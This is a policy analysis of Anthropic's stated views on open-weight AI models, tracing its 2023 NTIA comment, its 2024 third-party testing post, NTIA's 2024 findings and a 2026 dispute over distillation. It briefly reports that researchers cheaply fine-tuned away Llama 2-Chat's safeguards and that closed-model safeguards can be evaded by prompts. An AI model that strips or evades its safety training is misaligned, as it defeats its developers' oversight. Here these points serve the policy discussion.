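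The federal government has moved in the direction Anthropic preferred in one respect. Executive Order 14409, published that June in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its threshold on capabilities instead of compute. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval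 of new models. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would fall outside the framework.

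## What did Anthropic say about open-weight models?

Anthropic has no known filing in the consultation on open-weight models that NTIA opened in February 2024, but it published its views on open release on its own website two days before the deadline. In its 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic discussed model weights mainly as something to protect from theft. Anthropic didn't ask for a ban on open-weight models in either document, but both included proposals that could stop developers from releasing the most dangerous ones.

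### Why NTIA asked about weights

NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether websites that host models should refuse those that fail safety standards. It also asked about "responsible capability scaling policies", under which a company matches its safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic had published such a policy the previous September.

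A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It can't recall them, and, as NTIA explained in its July 2024 report, it can't see what people do with them on their own computers. Users can also train the safeguards away. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without reducing its performance. People can get around the safeguards on closed models too, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through the developer's interface. But the developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers send and add safety examples to their fine-tuning. NTIA found that these defences don't work reliably once the weights are public.

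The developer's loss of control also has benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending confidential records to the developer, and academics who can't afford to train a large model can study someone else's.

### Did Anthropic file a comment?

Anthropic probably did not respond to NTIA's request for comment on open-weight models. NTIA posted the comments it received on Regulations.gov, and the endnotes to its report quote dozens of them, including comments from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. This evidence is incomplete because NTIA had no obligation to quote everyone. One endnote does cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to release only models that pass its safety tests.

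The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selective survey by a non-profit that promotes open-source software, does not list Anthropic either. It also leaves out OpenAI, which did file, so Anthropic's absence is weak evidence that it did not.

Anthropic had at least one other chance to tell the government what it thought about open models. According to the Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models*, the company attended a roundtable before the deadline, along with Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and several non-profits. The readout lists the topics discussed but not who said what.

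### What the 2023 comment said about weights

Anthropic discussed model weights in 2023 when NTIA asked what AI could learn from cybersecurity. Several large technology companies already required employees to get a second person's time-limited approval before accessing sensitive data. Anthropic wanted AI labs to require two people's approval for access to weights, which would make the weights much harder to steal. It also wanted regulators to impose secure software standards on frontier AI, including one written by NIST.

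A model's weights could take tens of millions of dollars of computing to produce, and someone who stole them could misuse the model. Anthropic was reluctant to give auditors a copy because it worried about theft.

Protection against theft is irrelevant to a developer that chooses to publish its weights, but two of Anthropic's other proposals could affect such a developer. One was its tentative idea of tracking exported weights and code. Anthropic didn't say whether posting weights online would count as an export. If it did, tracking would achieve little, because people can pass copies to one another without telling anyone. To control where the weights went, the government would have to prevent their publication. The other proposal was that the government consider "controlling and monitoring access to advanced AI models", which is broad enough to include restricting the publication of weights.

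The second was the rule that a model exceeding a risk threshold could not be deployed without adequate safeguards. A closed developer could filter outputs or vet customers, but an open-weight developer has fewer options because users can remove the safeguards it adds. The rule would therefore be harder to meet for open-weight models, even though Anthropic didn't single them out.

Anthropic warned NTIA that without more public investment, "a handful of private actors" with mainly commercial motives would control the future of AI. Its remedy was the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give academics and other researchers access to large-scale computing. That would help universities build and test models, but it would not replace a free frontier model for a small business that needs a finished product.

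### The March 2024 post

Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* on 25 March 2024. It is a policy post, not a filing, and it doesn't mention NTIA's consultation.

Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of existing AI systems, "perhaps even all of them", were safe to release openly. It credited open research with much of the field's progress, and open-source software with improving security by letting more people look for weaknesses. It was concerned about the most capable future models. Anthropic called whether they could cause serious harm an unresolved question, but said that if they could, developers would have to change what they published.

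Anthropic gave the example of a developer that discovers a serious way to misuse its model. If the model is closed, the developer can add classifiers that detect and block the misuse, or let only identified customers fine-tune the model, under a contract that forbids the misuse. To publish the same model's weights safely, the developer would have to train the model to resist the misuse and make sure that nobody could undo this with further training. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be very costly. NTIA's findings on safeguards suggest that no one could do it reliably in 2024.

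Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not an impartial actor", since it mainly develops proprietary systems, and said it lacked the legitimacy to decide what others could release. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and dangerous behaviours, then test only the largest models, open and closed, for them. Each model would first go through a quick automated test, designed to err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers, and experts would investigate any model it flagged. Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models.

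This is fairer than letting Anthropic judge its competitors, but testing every model for the same misuses burdens some developers more than others. A realistic test of an open model has to let the tester fine-tune it, because anyone who downloads it can. A closed model might pass with its filters on but fail if its developer published the weights. That difference is reasonable, since the test should reflect how people could use each model. But it means whoever sets the pass mark could decide whether anyone may publish a frontier model's weights. Anthropic conceded that ideas like these were prone to regulatory capture, in which a wealthy company bends the rules in its own favour.

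### Marginal risk and the competing filings

Many of those who did file wanted NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. A comment from Stanford and Princeton researchers defined this as how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or existing technologies such as search engines (Stanford HAI, 2024). For example, an open model that writes phishing emails adds little marginal risk if criminals can get equally good emails from a closed chatbot.

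NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, was already receptive. Six days before the deadline, he told an audience that the agency had learned the importance of this comparison (Davidson, 2024, *National Security and Open Weight Models*). He also preferred to think of a "gradient of openness" rather than a simple choice between open and closed. For instance, a developer could give its weights to vetted researchers but not to the public.

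Meta (2024), which publishes the weights of its Llama models, also asked for a marginal risk analysis. It wanted common standards for evaluating models and argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest. OpenAI (2024) was more concerned about later models. In a passage NTIA quoted, it argued that developers would need to become "increasingly sophisticated in deciding whether and how to deploy a model" as the stakes rose, though it accepted that experts disagreed about how likely catastrophic risks were and how soon they might arise. OpenAI's position is close to Anthropic's view in its March post.

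According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the venture capital firm a16z warned NTIA about general claims that open models are risky, especially claims from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". Databricks, which develops open models, thought developers should be free to publish weights, even those of frontier models.

a16z's charge would apply to Anthropic, as the company's own admission of partiality suggests. But a commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and a venture capital firm or a developer of open models has interests of its own. NTIA had no model to sell, and it agreed that safeguards are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

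The marginal risk test has a weakness because its baseline changes with each release. If a developer compares each open model only with the previous one, ten small increases in danger could add up to a large one. NTIA partly anticipated this when it cautioned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. The evidence was also thin. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk but concluded that "poor empirical evidence" was one reason for the controversy over open models.

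One test that Anthropic's post proposes is whether a model can "meaningfully speed up" the creation of bioweapons. This is a test of marginal risk, though the post doesn't use that term, because testers can only answer it by comparing what people could do with the model to what they could do without it.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. The extra risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably depended on the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. NTIA recommended that the government prepare for later models in three steps:

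1. Collect evidence, through research, standards and, if appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures for open and closed models.
2. Evaluate it, by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones and agreeing on benchmarks that would signal a need for action.
3. Act on the results, by restricting access to models or reducing the risk in some other way.

An appendix uses illustrative thresholds to show how an agency might choose between these responses, of which controlling weights is one. If someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to build a weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions, the agency could consider restricting either the model or the materials. If the user needed a doctorate and the materials were heavily regulated, the agency could choose to do nothing.

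NTIA admitted that this approach might be too slow, since evidence of a danger might emerge only after someone had released the model. It suggested using tests of the leading closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to match closed ones within months or years. Commenters disagreed about how much time that would give the government. The Center for AI Policy estimated the lag at about a year and a half. Stability AI said the lag had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten, while Meta thought it impossible to give a general estimate.

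Anthropic's proposed tests would have supplied some of that early warning, but Anthropic and NTIA differed on when to intervene. NTIA would have considered restrictions once the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed their marginal benefits. Anthropic praised the benefits of openness but didn't explain how much those benefits should count if a model failed a test.

### The 2026 dispute

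The argument resumed in July 2026, after the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building Kimi K3, an open-weight model, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a method called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, then signed an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

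David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop until it could "kneecap open source". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's reluctance about open models to commercial strategy, because they compete with the models it sells.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out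 of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Anthropic did not call for a ban on open-weight models as a category in either the 2023 comment or the 2024 post, which supports Amodei on that narrow point. The demand for mandatory tests is also consistent with Anthropic's 2023 call for compulsory red teaming.

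But "never advocated for a ban" omits part of Anthropic's position. In 2023 Anthropic raised the possibility of controlling access to advanced models, and in 2024 it wrote that developers might have to change what they released at the frontier. A mandatory pre-release test would effectively ban any open model that failed it. How many models this would affect depends partly on whether researchers can make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Amodei pointed to promising work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio, and said that testing should determine how risky open models are.

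Amodei also claimed that he and Anthropic had consistently advocated all three of his measures. The 2023 comment gives less support to the other two. It only suggests exploring a registry of advanced chips, and it doesn't mention distillation. However, his claim covers more than that one filing.

Before Amodei's statement, The Next Web accused Anthropic of a different inconsistency. In June the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce the rule. It objected that the restriction was disproportionate because other models offered the same capability. Defenders of Chinese open models could make the same objection to a ban on those models. The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic was asking to keep selling access to models it controlled, which it could still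 monitor or withdraw. The Next Web acknowledged that this distinction is coherent, and also convenient for a company that sells access.

Amodei disagreed more deeply with the open letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The claim is plausible in cybersecurity because, as NTIA had pointed out in 2024, a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it. Amodei expected biology to be different because an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.
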